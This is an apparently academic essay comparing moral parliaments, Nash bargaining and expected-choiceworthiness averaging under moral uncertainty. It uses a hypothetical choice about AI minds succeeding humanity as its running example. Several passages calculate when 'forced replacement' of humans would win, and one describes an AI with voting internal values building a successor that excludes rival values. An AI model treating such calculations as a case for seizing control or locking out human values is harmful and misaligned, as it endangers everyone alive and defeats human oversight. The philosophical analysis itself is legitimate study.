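Each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, the totalists by 0.04 and the deontologists by 0.02. But if both cheat, both end up much worse off than if they had kept their word, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to make deals but do not explain what makes the deals binding.

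Ecoffet and Lehman found that compromise fails without binding deals. They gave their agents a trolley problem with three choices: do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and deontology favoured doing nothing. Diverting was a reasonable compromise, but the agents essentially never chose it. They chose the option favoured by whichever theory had slightly more credence.

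The simplest solution is to stipulate that delegates keep their promises. Another is to change the voting method so that they have no reason to cheat. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) ask each voter for two ballots, one naming a consensus option and one naming a fall-back. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the winner is the option named on a randomly drawn fall-back ballot.

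If the delegates all write "divided future" on their consensus ballots and their own favourites on their fall-back ballots, none of them gains by voting differently. For example, a totalist who writes anything else on her consensus ballot brings back the original lottery, and her expected score falls from 0.90 to 0.58.

However, requiring unanimity would let a single delegate out of 100 block the agreement, and an absolutist who regards any resources for AI minds as a betrayal might do so. The method also doesn't settle which compromise to choose. If all the delegates expected the others to write "peaceful succession", each would have the same reason to write it too.

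### Threats and bluffs

Once delegates can bargain, they can also threaten each other. Suppose the totalists insist on voting for forced replacement while the other 60 delegates vote for a divided future. The person-affecting delegates might announce that they will vote for no succession unless the totalists back down. Carrying out this threat would lower their own expected score slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56, but it would lower the totalists' score much more, from 0.94 to 0.76. The totalists would do better to accept a divided future, which gives them 0.90.

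The threat leads to a good result in this case, but threats won't necessarily favour the more reasonable side in general. They favour delegates who can do a lot of harm while giving up little, which has nothing to do with how probable their theory is. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail by stipulation, but admitted in a comment that he and Ord had not fully specified what this meant.

Such a specification is hard to write. A totalist who votes for forced replacement is voting for her sincere first choice, but that choice is also everyone else's worst outcome, so it is unclear whether her refusal to compromise counts as a threat. One possible rule is that a delegate may vote only for her favourite option or for a compromise she has agreed to. This would prevent the person-affecting delegates' manoeuvre but would still allow the totalists to refuse to compromise.

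Delegates could also lie about their preferences. A divided future is worth 0.95 to the deontologists, but they could claim that it is worth only 0.60, barely better than the lottery, and demand a larger share for humans in return for agreeing to it. One contributor to the online discussion predicted that every rational delegate would exaggerate like this, because delegates who seem to be conceding more can get more in return.

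Newberry and Ord note that most voting systems reward voters for misrepresenting their preferences, a result known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They reply that we can stipulate that the delegates are honest, since the parliament is imaginary. This seems reasonable, because the person using the parliament already knows, or has to estimate, how much each option matters according to each theory, and she gains nothing by imagining delegates who hide it.

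Other contributors wanted to go further and replace the clever delegates with a fixed procedure for accepting or rejecting deals, so that nobody would have to guess what a very intelligent negotiator might come up with. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also doubt that voting suits theories that specify how much better one option is than another. A ballot records only the choice, so information about strength of preference can enter only through the negotiations.

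In a vote on AI succession, a majority could also use a single vote to exclude the minority for good. One participant in the online discussion described an AI whose values come from several theories that vote, and which is about to build a more powerful successor. Every theory that the successor would represent has a reason to vote for it, even if the successor leaves the others out. The participant reported that two workshops had looked for a voting system that reliably prevents this and found none.

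The totalists could do something similar by voting to hand the future to AI minds that care only about total wellbeing. If the delegates expect a lottery, each has some reason to agree in advance never to support such a proposal, since she might be among those excluded. But as another participant pointed out, a delegate who expects to get the chance to lock her opponents out first might refuse.

### Votes that go round in circles

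Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as a major theoretical defect of their approach. They imagine three equally likely theories that rank three options differently. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a version of the Condorcet paradox in voting theory.

With the scores used so far, the problem does not arise, since a divided future beats each of the other options by 60 to 40. But it would take only two changes of opinion to produce a cycle. Suppose the person-affecting delegates decided that despair in the last generation would be worse than doing without the wealth and medicine of advanced AI. Suppose the deontologists also decided that a divided future would probably end in war, and that it would be better for humanity to die out peacefully. If we leave out forced replacement, the rankings would be:

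| Delegates | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalists (40) | Peaceful succession | Divided future | No succession |
| Person-affecting (20) | Divided future | No succession | Peaceful succession |
| Deontologists (40) | No succession | Peaceful succession | Divided future |

If the parliament compares two options at a time, it prefers a divided future to no succession by 60 to 40, peaceful succession to a divided future by 80 to 20, and no succession to peaceful succession by 60 to 40. Someone who started with no succession and followed each vote would change her policy three times and end up where she began. If each change used up resources that all the delegates valued, they would all agree that she should have kept her original policy.

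Newberry and Ord agree that a single vote covering every choice a person will ever make would remove this problem but would be far too complicated to give anyone practical guidance. They recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions that have serious moral stakes and fairly well-defined options.

AI succession may not fit that description well. Nobody is likely to face a single decision about whether AI should replace humanity. People will more likely decide whether to allow one kind of AI system, then whether such systems can own property, then how much land or energy they can buy. A parliament that met separately for each decision could end up with an outcome that none of its delegates would have voted for.

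Newberry and Ord also argue that every alternative has a comparable flaw. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any rule for handling uncertainty about facts must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, be too timid about them, or produce intransitive verdicts. The moral equivalent of recklessness is fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence decides everything because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord conclude that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting intransitivity. On their view, someone who finds cycles intolerable has to choose between the other two flaws.

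### Is it cheating to deceive the delegates?

The false lottery can look ad hoc. The delegates are supposed to be expert negotiators who understand one another's positions, yet they never notice that the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the deception. They reply that the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate whatever we like about them and the lie wrongs nobody.

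Uncertainty about who will win also seems to encourage compromise. In a variant of their experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent against an opponent whose values varied at random, so it could not predict whether it would win. The agents then sometimes diverted the trolley, a middle course they had almost never taken before.

But the false belief can also lead the delegates to vote badly. Suppose the 60 delegates who oppose forced replacement have to choose among three ways of keeping AI minds from inheriting anything: a treaty, a ban on advanced chips, and a permanent human veto over AI systems. They care little which one they get, so they split 20–20–20. Because they expect a lottery, they see no point in uniting behind one option, which would still leave forced replacement with a 40% chance. The totalists would get nothing from any of the three, so they vote for forced replacement.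 It wins with 40 votes, although 60% of the delegates consider it the worst option. If the 60 had known the real rule, they could have prevented this by uniting.

The parliament's verdict depends on how finely one divides the options, much as My Favourite Theory's verdict depends on how finely one divides the theories. The parliament could instead let delegates approve as many options as they like, or vote on two options at a time, though pairwise votes can produce Condorcet cycles.

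It might be better to find a method that works even when the delegates know the rules. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, claim to have found two voting methods that give minorities their fair share of power and promote consensus even if people vote strategically. Both methods use chance, though not too heavily, so the person whose parliament it is would have to be willing to accept the result of a random draw. It is hard to imagine a decent person doing that if the result were forced replacement.

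## What does Nash bargaining recommend?

Newberry and Ord let the delegates make whatever deals they like before the vote, but don't specify which deal they would reach when several would suit everyone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the vote and model only the bargaining, using a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

### The formula

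The bargainers are the moral theories themselves. Besides the options, scores and credences, the model needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed if the bargainers reach no agreement. A theory's gain from an option is its score for that option minus its score for the disagreement point. To find the Nash bargaining solution, raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product. With the credences used so far, that is:

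product = (totalists' gain)^0.4 × (person-affecting delegates' gain)^0.2 × (deontologists' gain)^0.4

Multiplying the gains favours options that spread them evenly. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give the example of two equal bargainers choosing between an option that gives each a gain of 4 and one that gives them gains of 2 and 6. Both options total 8, but the first has the higher product, 16 against 12. If any theory gains nothing, the product is zero.

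The exponents give more probable theories more influence. They also solve My Favourite Theory's counting problem. If the totalists split into two groups of 20% with the same scores, their two factors multiply back into the original one, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4.

Nash proved that, for equal bargainers, maximizing the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. First, rescaling one party's scores must not change the outcome. Second, no available alternative may be better for someone and worse for nobody. Third, parties in identical positions must do equally well. Fourth, removing an option that the parties would have rejected must not change what they choose. When credences are unequal, the third condition has to be replaced, since the parties are no longer in identical positions.

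The first condition matters most for AI succession. If the totalists multiply all their scores by 10^58 to reflect the number of lives they think are at stake, every option's product rises by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The delegates can therefore bargain without agreeing on a common unit of moral value, but they also gain no extra influence by claiming that more is at stake overall.

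Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also count lotteries over the options as options, and score them by the same weighted average as before. For example, a totalist gives a score of 0.5 to a coin flip between forced replacement and no succession.

### What happens if they don't agree?

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is usually a fact about what happens next, such as a strike. There is no such fact about theories bargaining inside one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and they consider three kinds:

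- Anti-utopia: every theory gets the lowest score it gives to any available option.
- Random dictator: the lottery that the delegates face if they make no deals, with each theory's favourite option winning in proportion to the theory's credence.
- An outside default: something fixed independently of the scores, such as doing nothing.

For the four succession options, the anti-utopia point is 0 for every delegation. The totalists' zero comes from no succession and the other delegations' zeros come from forced replacement, so no single option is that bad for everyone. The anti-utopia point is only a baseline for measuring gains.

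### Forced replacement against no succession

Suppose again that the parliament can only choose between forced replacement and no succession, and let q be the chance of forced replacement. The totalists' expected score is then q, the deontologists' is 1 − q, and the person-affecting delegates' is 0.8 × (1 − q). With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, these scores are also the gains, so the product is:

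q^0.4 × (0.8 × (1 − q))^0.2 × (1 − q)^0.4 = 0.8^0.2 × q^0.4 × (1 − q)^0.6

The factor 0.8^0.2 is constant, so it doesn't affect which q is best. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.4/q = 0.6/(1 − q), so q = 0.4. If the credence in totalism were p instead of 40%, the same steps would give q = p. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this result for any two options and two theories that disagree about them. It extends to three theories here because the person-affecting delegates and the deontologists both want q as low as possible, so they behave like one party with a combined credence of 60%.

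So Nash bargaining gives forced replacement a 40% chance. Newberry and Ord only pretend to hold this lottery, but Nash bargaining actually recommends it. Using random dictatorship as the disagreement point gives the same answer, since any change to the lottery makes one side worse off.

The formula also gives certain forced replacement and certain no succession the same product, zero, because each leaves one side with nothing. A 40/60 lottery between them scores about 0.49. Someone following the formula would therefore be indifferent between killing eight billion people and keeping humans in control, but would prefer a gamble between the two to either of them. This breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options can't be better than both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation as an objection in itself,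 because any real alternative to maximising an expected value has to break one of the theory's axioms. Preferring the gamble still seems like a good reason not to use the method for a choice this stark.

Kaczmarek and colleagues face the same difficulty in a smaller case. Someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence that she should not. Bargaining gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer an alternative in which the theories bargain as if a lottery would decide, but the person then takes the likeliest option. This would rule out succession, since the lottery gives it only a 40% chance. The alternative is very close to Bostrom's trick, and it also brings back the abrupt switch at 50%.

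### Four options

The gamble disappears when peaceful succession and a divided future are available. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, the products are:

| Option | Calculation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Forced replacement | 1^0.4 × 0^0.2 × 0^0.4 | 0 |
| No succession | 0^0.4 × 0.80^0.2 × 1^0.4 | 0 |
| Peaceful succession | 0.95^0.4 × 0.95^0.2 × 0.80^0.4 | 0.887 |
| Divided future | 0.90^0.4 × 1^0.2 × 0.95^0.4 | 0.939 |

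Nash bargaining recommends a divided future. Peaceful succession would raise the totalists' score slightly but lower the deontologists' score by a much larger proportion, and the two delegations have equal weight.

No lottery over these options has a higher Nash product than choosing the divided future for certain. Shifting a small probability from the divided future to another option changes each delegation's score by a small percentage, and the product rises only if the credence-weighted average of those changes is positive. To test this, we can divide each delegation's score for the other option by its score for the divided future and check whether the weighted average of these ratios is above 1. For peaceful succession, the average is 0.4 × 0.95/0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95/1 + 0.4 × 0.80/0.95, or about 0.95. For no succession it is 0.58, and for forced replacement 0.44, so every small shift lowers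 the product. Larger shifts lower it too, because the logarithm of the product is concave.

The random-dictator point, worth 0.58 to the totalists, 0.52 to the person-affecting delegates and 0.59 to the deontologists, leads to the same choice.

| Delegates | Gain from peaceful succession | Gain from a divided future |
|---|---|---|
| Totalists | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Person-affecting | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Deontologists | 0.21 | 0.36 |

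Nash bargaining recommends a divided future, which has a Nash product of 0.364, compared with 0.304 for peaceful succession. Forced replacement and no succession aren't eligible, because each leaves at least one delegation worse off than the lottery. No new lottery beats a divided future here either.

Kaczmarek and colleagues get this result with a slightly different method. In choices between distinct options, the theories in their model hold lottery tickets in proportion to credence and may make contracts before the draw. The model uses Nash's original formula without the exponents, so credence only affects what happens if the theories don't agree on a contract. On the succession scores, a divided future still wins, by 0.055 to 0.033.

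### A default can give one view a veto

The outside default works very differently. Humans control the planet now, so one might assume that they keep control if there is no agreement. With no succession as the disagreement point, the totalists start from 0, the person-affecting delegates from 0.80 and the deontologists from 1.

The deontologists already have the best score on their scale, so every other option, and every lottery that includes one, would leave them worse off. In Greaves's version of the model, an act is eligible only if it scores at least as well as the disagreement point on every theory, so the only eligible choice is no succession. The deontologists can block a divided future even though they would lose only 0.05 from it and the totalists would gain 0.90.

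The amount of credence in this kind of deontology makes no difference. Credences enter as exponents, which only help to choose among eligible options, and here only one option is eligible. A person with 99% credence in totalism and 1% in this kind of deontology would therefore have to reject every form of succession. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a general version of this problem. If the disagreement point is already good by the standards of a theory with low credence, the requirement that no theory do worse than at that point can exclude nearly every option the likelier theories favor.

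The side that likes the default has the veto. Suppose we believed that AI would take over by force unless people agreed to prevent it. On the scores in the table, the totalists would then start from 1, and because nothing could improve on that, they could veto every peaceful option. This second veto is less secure than the first because it depends on the totalists preferring force to peaceful succession by 0.05. A totalist who doubted that violent successors would live well would not have that preference.

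Neither default obviously describes what would happen if nobody decided anything. In the no-succession option, humans keep control for good, which would probably take a lot of deliberate effort. If firms keep handing decisions to machines because their competitors do, doing nothing could lead to almost any of the four outcomes.

An uncertain default weakens both vetoes. If the default were a coin flip between forced replacement and no succession, the totalists and deontologists would each start from 0.5 and the person-affecting delegates from 0.4. They would all gain from a divided future, which would have the highest Nash product, 0.455 against 0.398 for peaceful succession. More generally, a deontologist prefers a certain divided future to the default whenever the default carries more than a 5% chance of forced replacement. If that chance is smaller but not zero, she would still accept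 a lottery between no succession and a divided future, provided the divided future was unlikely enough. Her veto therefore holds in full only if she is certain that humans would keep control without a deal, and that certainty seems hard to justify.

A very bad default can also weaken the bargaining position of the delegations that fear it. In the earlier choice between forced replacement and no succession, suppose that disagreement would lead to a war that destroyed humans and AI minds alike. Totalists would score the war about 0, roughly the same as no succession, since both leave nearly all the potential wellbeing unrealised. If the other delegations thought the war was as far below forced replacement as forced replacement is below no succession, Nash bargaining would give forced replacement an 80% chance instead of 40%, with the same credences. This is because the delegations that dread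 the war have more to lose from a breakdown, so they concede more.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this effect is strong enough for a theory with very low credence to determine the choice completely. The disagreement point has to be far worse than the unlikely theory's favourite option according to the likelier theory, and not too bad according to the unlikely one. In the succession case, Nash bargaining would recommend that someone with 1% credence in totalism choose forced replacement for certain if, according to the other theories, the gap between no succession and the war were more than a hundred times the gap between no succession and forced replacement. This condition is extreme, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases ever meet one like it. With all four options available, the war in the milder example still leads the parliament to choose a divided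 future.

### When does forced replacement return?

With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, forced replacement could not win the four-way bargain at 40% credence in totalism. We can calculate exactly when that changes.

Let b be the share of the totalists' best outcome that they get from the best peaceful deal. Suppose the delegates consider mixing that deal with a chance q of forced replacement. The totalists' score becomes q + (1 − q) × b. Forced replacement is worth 0 to everybody else, so their scores all shrink in proportion to 1 − q. If totalism has credence p, the delegates will choose the q that maximises:

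p × log(q + (1 − q) × b) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

q = (p − b) / (1 − b)

If p is less than b, the formula gives a negative number, so the best available choice is q = 0. Forced replacement is therefore part of the bargain only if the credence in totalism is higher than the share of the totalists' best outcome they can get peacefully.

On the scores in the table, b is 0.95, because the bargain moves from a divided future to peaceful succession long before credence in totalism reaches 95%. Forced replacement therefore has no chance at 95% credence, a 20% chance at 96%, a 40% chance at 97% and an 80% chance at 99%. The two-option result is the special case where b is 0, because the totalists' only alternative to force is worth nothing to them.

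Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a simple example that fits the same rule. Each of two theories scores its own favourite option at 1 and the other's favourite at 0, and both score a third option at 0.7. Nash bargaining picks the third option when the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the bargain gives some chance to the favourite of the theory with more credence.

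Nash bargaining and voting both start to allow forced replacement at about 93% credence in totalism. Under voting, the totalists would then refuse peaceful succession and forced replacement would win outright, whereas under Nash bargaining the chance of force rises gradually. It is unclear whether the gradual increase is an improvement. A 40% chance of killing everyone alive is an expected 3.2 billion deaths, and the person following the model would still have 3% credence that killing them is a monstrous crime.

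The rule is most useful for showing that force becomes attractive to totalists when their alternatives are poor. If the best peaceful deal gave them only half of what they wanted, forced replacement would enter the bargain once credence in totalism passed 50%. If peaceful succession meant only the tiny loss from a century's delay that the longtermists' figures imply, that credence would have to be within about one part in 10^13 of certainty. People who want to prevent forced replacement therefore have some reason to make peaceful options better for totalists, even if they think totalism is false.

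Disturbingly, the rule also doesn't depend on how bad the other delegations think forced replacement is, as long as it is their worst option. Deontologists who think killing eight billion people is the worst crime imaginable have no more power to prevent it than deontologists who think it is only slightly worse than the other options, because the anti-utopia point sets each delegation's worst option at zero.

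### When the deontologists care only about killing

If the deontologists drop the duty to keep humanity going and object only to harming living people, they score forced replacement 0 and the other three options 1.

Peaceful succession then wins, with a Nash product of 0.970 against 0.959 for a divided future. The deontologists still help to exclude forced replacement, but they are indifferent among the other options. That leaves 40% credence in totalism, which ranks peaceful succession higher, against 20% in the person-affecting view, which ranks a divided future higher.

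This version of deontology also has three equally good favourites, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random-dictator point isn't well defined when a theory has more than one. If no succession is the default, these deontologists no longer mind a divided future but gain nothing from it, so its Nash product is zero, the same as for no succession. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest treating either choice as appropriate when a bargainer is indifferent to a deal, which seems sensible.

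The second result is stranger. Imagine that the deontologists who accept the duty to keep humanity going decide that forced replacement is even worse than the table suggests, and nothing else about their view changes. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, this moves the parliament closer to the totalists.

This is because gains are measured from the worst option. Suppose forced replacement is k times as far below no succession as before. Rescaling a theory's scores makes no difference, so we can rescale the deontologists' scores to put forced replacement back at 0 and no succession back at 1. The distance between peaceful succession and a divided future then becomes 0.15/k.

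| How much worse forced replacement becomes (k) | Deontologists' score for peaceful succession | Deontologists' score for a divided future | Product for peaceful succession | Product for a divided future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as before) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.939 |
| 5.4 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| 20 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.966 | 0.958 |

Peaceful succession overtakes a divided future at about 5.4 times. If lotteries are allowed, the bargain starts to include some chance of peaceful succession at about 5 times and recommends it outright from about 5.9 times. Using the random-dictator point doesn't avoid the problem, since the two options then switch places at about 4.4 times.

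So the more the deontologists abhor killing, the less their wish for humanity to survive counts. They use nearly all their bargaining power to avoid a massacre that the totalists were willing to forgo in return for almost nothing.

A deontologist with ordinary views could produce this result. The scores in the table make forced replacement five times as bad as peaceful succession, relative to no succession, and multiplying by 5.4 makes it 27 times as bad. Many deontologists would surely think that killing eight billion people is more than 27 times as bad as people freely having no more children. If they are right, Nash bargaining with an anti-utopia point recommends peaceful succession, and the divided future wins only with scores that most of them would reject.

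### Absolute constraints

Absolutists refuse to put a finite number on how bad forced replacement would be, and they also hold that no better outcome justifies any risk of it.

The model excludes absolutist theories because it assumes that every theory evaluates risks by averaging scores. Suppose an absolutist ranks avoiding succession first, peaceful succession second and forced replacement last. If her ranking came from averaged scores, she would prefer a gamble between avoiding succession and forced replacement to certain peaceful succession, as long as the chance of forced replacement was small enough. But she would reject that gamble even if the chance were one in a trillion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that excluding such theories is "a little awkward" and don't know how to adapt bargaining theory to include them. They note that maximising expected choiceworthiness, which picks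 the option with the highest credence-weighted average score, has the same limitation. Less rigid deontological theories do fit the model.

The two obvious ways to approximate an absolutist give different answers. One is to make forced replacement enormously bad but still finite. As k grows, the deontologists' scores for the other three options all approach 1, so they end up bargaining as if they cared only about killing, and peaceful succession wins.

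The other is to remove forced replacement from the list before the bargaining starts. The anti-utopia point then changes, because each theory's worst option is now one of the remaining three. The totalists start from 0, and the person-affecting delegates and the deontologists both start from 0.80. Peaceful succession gives the deontologists no gain, and the no-succession option gives the other two delegations no gain. A divided future wins because it is the only option that gives all three a gain.

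So merely including forced replacement among the options can change the result, even though the bargain gives it no chance of happening. Nash's fourth condition was meant to prevent this, but it applies only if the disagreement point stays the same.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognise the problem in a different case. A grant-maker called Abdullah is deciding among several reasonable charities when he gets an application to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines. No moral theory he finds plausible would fund it, so the application shouldn't change which of the other charities he supports. But if the rat experiment becomes one theory's worst option, it can move the anti-utopia point. They suggest calculating the point after removing any option that is worse than some alternative according to one theory and no better according to any other. This removes the rat experiment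 but not forced replacement, because totalists prefer forced replacement to every alternative.

Removing options by hand would also require someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on forced replacement to remove that option for every theory. Most people would welcome that result, but the same procedure would let any sufficiently strict theory remove whatever it forbids, however little credence it has.

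It can even make the formula useless. If forced replacement is no longer an option, deontologists who care only about killing are indifferent among the remaining options. They can't gain from any of them, so every product is zero. Greaves points out that the model falls "near-silent" whenever a person has some credence in a theory that values all the options equally, and says that this is bad. The natural fix is to let indifferent theories abstain. The other two delegations would then choose a divided future.

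### How good is the method?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find several advantages in Nash bargaining. It needs no common unit of moral value, it doesn't depend on how one counts theories, and it seems somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have two main objections to Nash bargaining. One is that its answer can change when a person treats two decisions together instead of separately. The other is that it can rate a lottery as highly as a compromise. They imagine a donor, James, who can't decide between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. Many people in his position want to split the money, and Nash bargaining can justify this even if each extra dollar does the same amount of good. But it gives an equal rating to choosing one charity with a suitably weighted coin and giving it everything. People who want to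 split their donations don't usually think a coin flip would be just as good. Someone who likes a divided future because it is a compromise would probably also think a lottery for the whole future would be worse.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that Nash bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The version they preferred first adjusts every theory's scores so they have the same spread, then takes the credence-weighted average. It also avoids the need for a natural common unit. They thought the most plausible defence of bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism.

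The published 2024 version is more favourable to bargaining. In it, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it an open question which of the two methods is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

Kaczmarek and colleagues are more optimistic and think the two main objections can be answered, the first with a principled way to decide which choices belong together and the second with their rule for avoiding random choices. They also criticise Greaves and Cotton-Barratt for choosing a disagreement point by looking for a reasonably simple one that gives satisfactory results. Their own disagreement point comes from an analogy with markets, in which each theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence and can spend it as it likes. This is a clearer rationale, but it works best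 for things that can be divided, such as money.

For AI succession, the disagreement point is the harder problem. Whether the model recommends a divided future or a permanent ban on AI successors can depend entirely on what we assume would happen without a deal, and we can't derive that assumption from the theories themselves.

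## Should a view count for more because it sees more at stake?

Totalists have some reason to object that Nash bargaining gives them no extra influence for believing that 10^58 lives depend on the outcome. Homeowners insure their houses although the chance of a claim is well under 1%, because losing the house would be so much worse than paying the premium. By the same reasoning, someone with a small credence in totalism might still follow it on AI succession, because a mistake would be so bad if totalism were true.

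"High stakes" has two meanings here. It can mean that a choice matters more on one theory than on another. Totalists think trillions of lives depend on who inherits the future, deontologists object to a violation of rights, and we might ask which matters more. It can also mean that a choice matters more than other choices on the same theory. A totalist may care far more about who gets the distant galaxies than about whether a town makes way for a data centre, and we can know this without comparing her theory with any other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that Nash bargaining can respond to stakes only in the second sense. Its main rival can respond to both.

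### Averaging the scores

To maximise expected choiceworthiness, we multiply each theory's score for an option by our credence in the theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. With the scores and credences used so far:

| Option | Calculation | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Forced replacement | 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.40 |
| No succession | 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 1 | 0.56 |
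| Peaceful succession | 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Divided future | 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.94 |

A divided future wins again, and this time no lottery can do better, because a lottery's average is never higher than its best option's.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends the method by analogy. People who are unsure about facts should maximise expected value, and it would be arbitrary to use a different rule for moral uncertainty. It makes sense to speak of the chance that totalism is true even if moral truths are necessary truths. The 1,000th digit of pi is also necessarily what it is, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

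They also describe Susan, who thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters and that it doesn't. One of her options is extremely wrong if it does, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and the third is slightly wrong either way. They think she should take the third option, although she is certain that it is wrong. A divided future is a similar hedge for someone torn between totalism and deontology, since neither theory ranks it first.

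Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt the analogy with gambling. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but moral theories may have no common unit. An absolutist deontologist sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, while some utilitarians judge outcomes only as better or worse. Kaczmarek and colleagues also think that someone torn between theories should look for the best compromise rather than the best gamble, which is what averaging gives.

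### When one theory has a larger scale

Every theory's scores have run from 0 to 1, so the average above assumes that each theory has the same amount at stake. Suppose instead that totalism's scale is M times larger. To make things hard for the totalists, give them only 10% credence and split the rest equally between the other two theories. The options then score:

- Forced replacement: 0.1M
- No succession: 0.81
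- Peaceful succession: 0.095M + 0.7875
- Divided future: 0.09M + 0.8775

A divided future wins when M is below 18, and peaceful succession wins when M is between 18 and 157.5. Above that, forced replacement wins, even though 90% of the credence is in theories that rank it last. With the earlier credences of 40%, 20% and 40%, the thresholds fall to 3.5 and 25.5.

If p is the credence in totalism and the rest is split equally among the other views, forced replacement wins when M exceeds 17.5 × (1 − p)/p. At 1% credence the threshold is about 1,730, and at one in a million, about 17.5 million. With any credence above zero, forced replacement wins if M is large enough.

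### How large is the multiplier?

Totalists and person-affecting delegates both think that a good year of life is worth having for someone already alive, and one way to find M is to start from that agreement. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) describes how to use such an agreement to set a common unit, so that the theories put the same value on a year of wellbeing for a living person and disagree only about whether future people count too. On this measure, the person-affecting delegates have about eight billion lives at stake and the totalists have up to 10^58, so M is up to roughly 10^48.

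A multiplier that large removes a protection against force that worked under voting and bargaining. Totalists would lose only one part in 10^13 of the value at stake by waiting a century for the last humans to die, which hardly affected the parliament. But an average with a common unit counts the lives themselves, and a century's delay could mean 10^45 fewer lives. The average would therefore favor force at any credence in totalism above about one in 10^35. Even if deontologists held that each killing was a trillion times worse than the loss of a life, the threshold would rise only to about one in 10^23.

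But the multiplier magnifies whatever preference the totalists have. They would rather spare everyone if peaceful succession caused no delay, or if they expected a violent takeover to make the future worse by more than one part in 10^13. That threshold is so small that a sensible totalist would probably expect a takeover to exceed it. Averaging would then reject forced replacement just as overwhelmingly. The protection this gives living people depends on a guess about what sort of AI would seize power.

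Another approach, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt preferred in 2019, gives every theory's scores the same spread. One version runs every theory's scores from 0 to 1, which sets M to 1 by stipulation. Another equalises the standard deviations, which changes almost nothing here because the standard deviation is 0.41 for the totalists' scores and 0.40 for each of the other two sets.

The drawback of equalising is that the result depends on which options are on the list. If we remove forced replacement and stretch each theory's remaining scores to run from 0 to 1 again, the divided future's lead over peaceful succession grows from 0.05 to 0.33. If the deontologists instead think forced replacement is even worse, the lead shrinks, and peaceful succession overtakes a divided future once forced replacement is six times as far below no succession as it is in the table. Under Nash bargaining, this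 happened at about 5.9 times. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that the two methods share many of the features they had hoped for, but in this example they also share a defect.

Another possibility is that all moral theories measure value on one universal scale, and that many versions of totalism rank options the same way but differ in how much is at stake. A person would then spread her credence over these versions. Greaves and Ord note that she could give very little credence to "hysterical" versions, which make everything a million times more important than seems natural. This wouldn't lower M much, since the totalists' large numbers come from counting ordinary lives at their ordinary value.

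Spreading credence over values of M can also make the answer depend on which theory's units are used. Suppose someone with 10% credence in totalism is 99% sure that M is 1 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is a million. Her average M is about 10,000, so forced replacement wins. If she measures everything in totalism's units instead, the other theories' scale has a 99% chance of being 1 and a 1% chance of being a millionth. That averages 0.99, so a divided future wins. Her beliefs about the ratio are the same in both calculations. To get a single answer, she would need to know how each theory sits on the universal scale, and it is hard to see how she could find out.

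### Why totalism tends to win

Greaves and Ord examine this kind of dominance in questions about population. They conclude that, if one maximises expected moral value, totalism eventually "overpowers" most rival views as the number of possible people grows, however little credence one has in it.

In one of their examples, the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Humanity would otherwise last a million years on average, or 10,000 generations, with seven billion people in each century. The reduction in risk is therefore worth a tenth of a generation's lives, while the sacrifice is worth a thousandth of a generation's lives. On totalism, the net benefit is 99 times the sacrifice, so a person should make the sacrifice if her credence in totalism is more than about 1% of her credence in person-affecting views.

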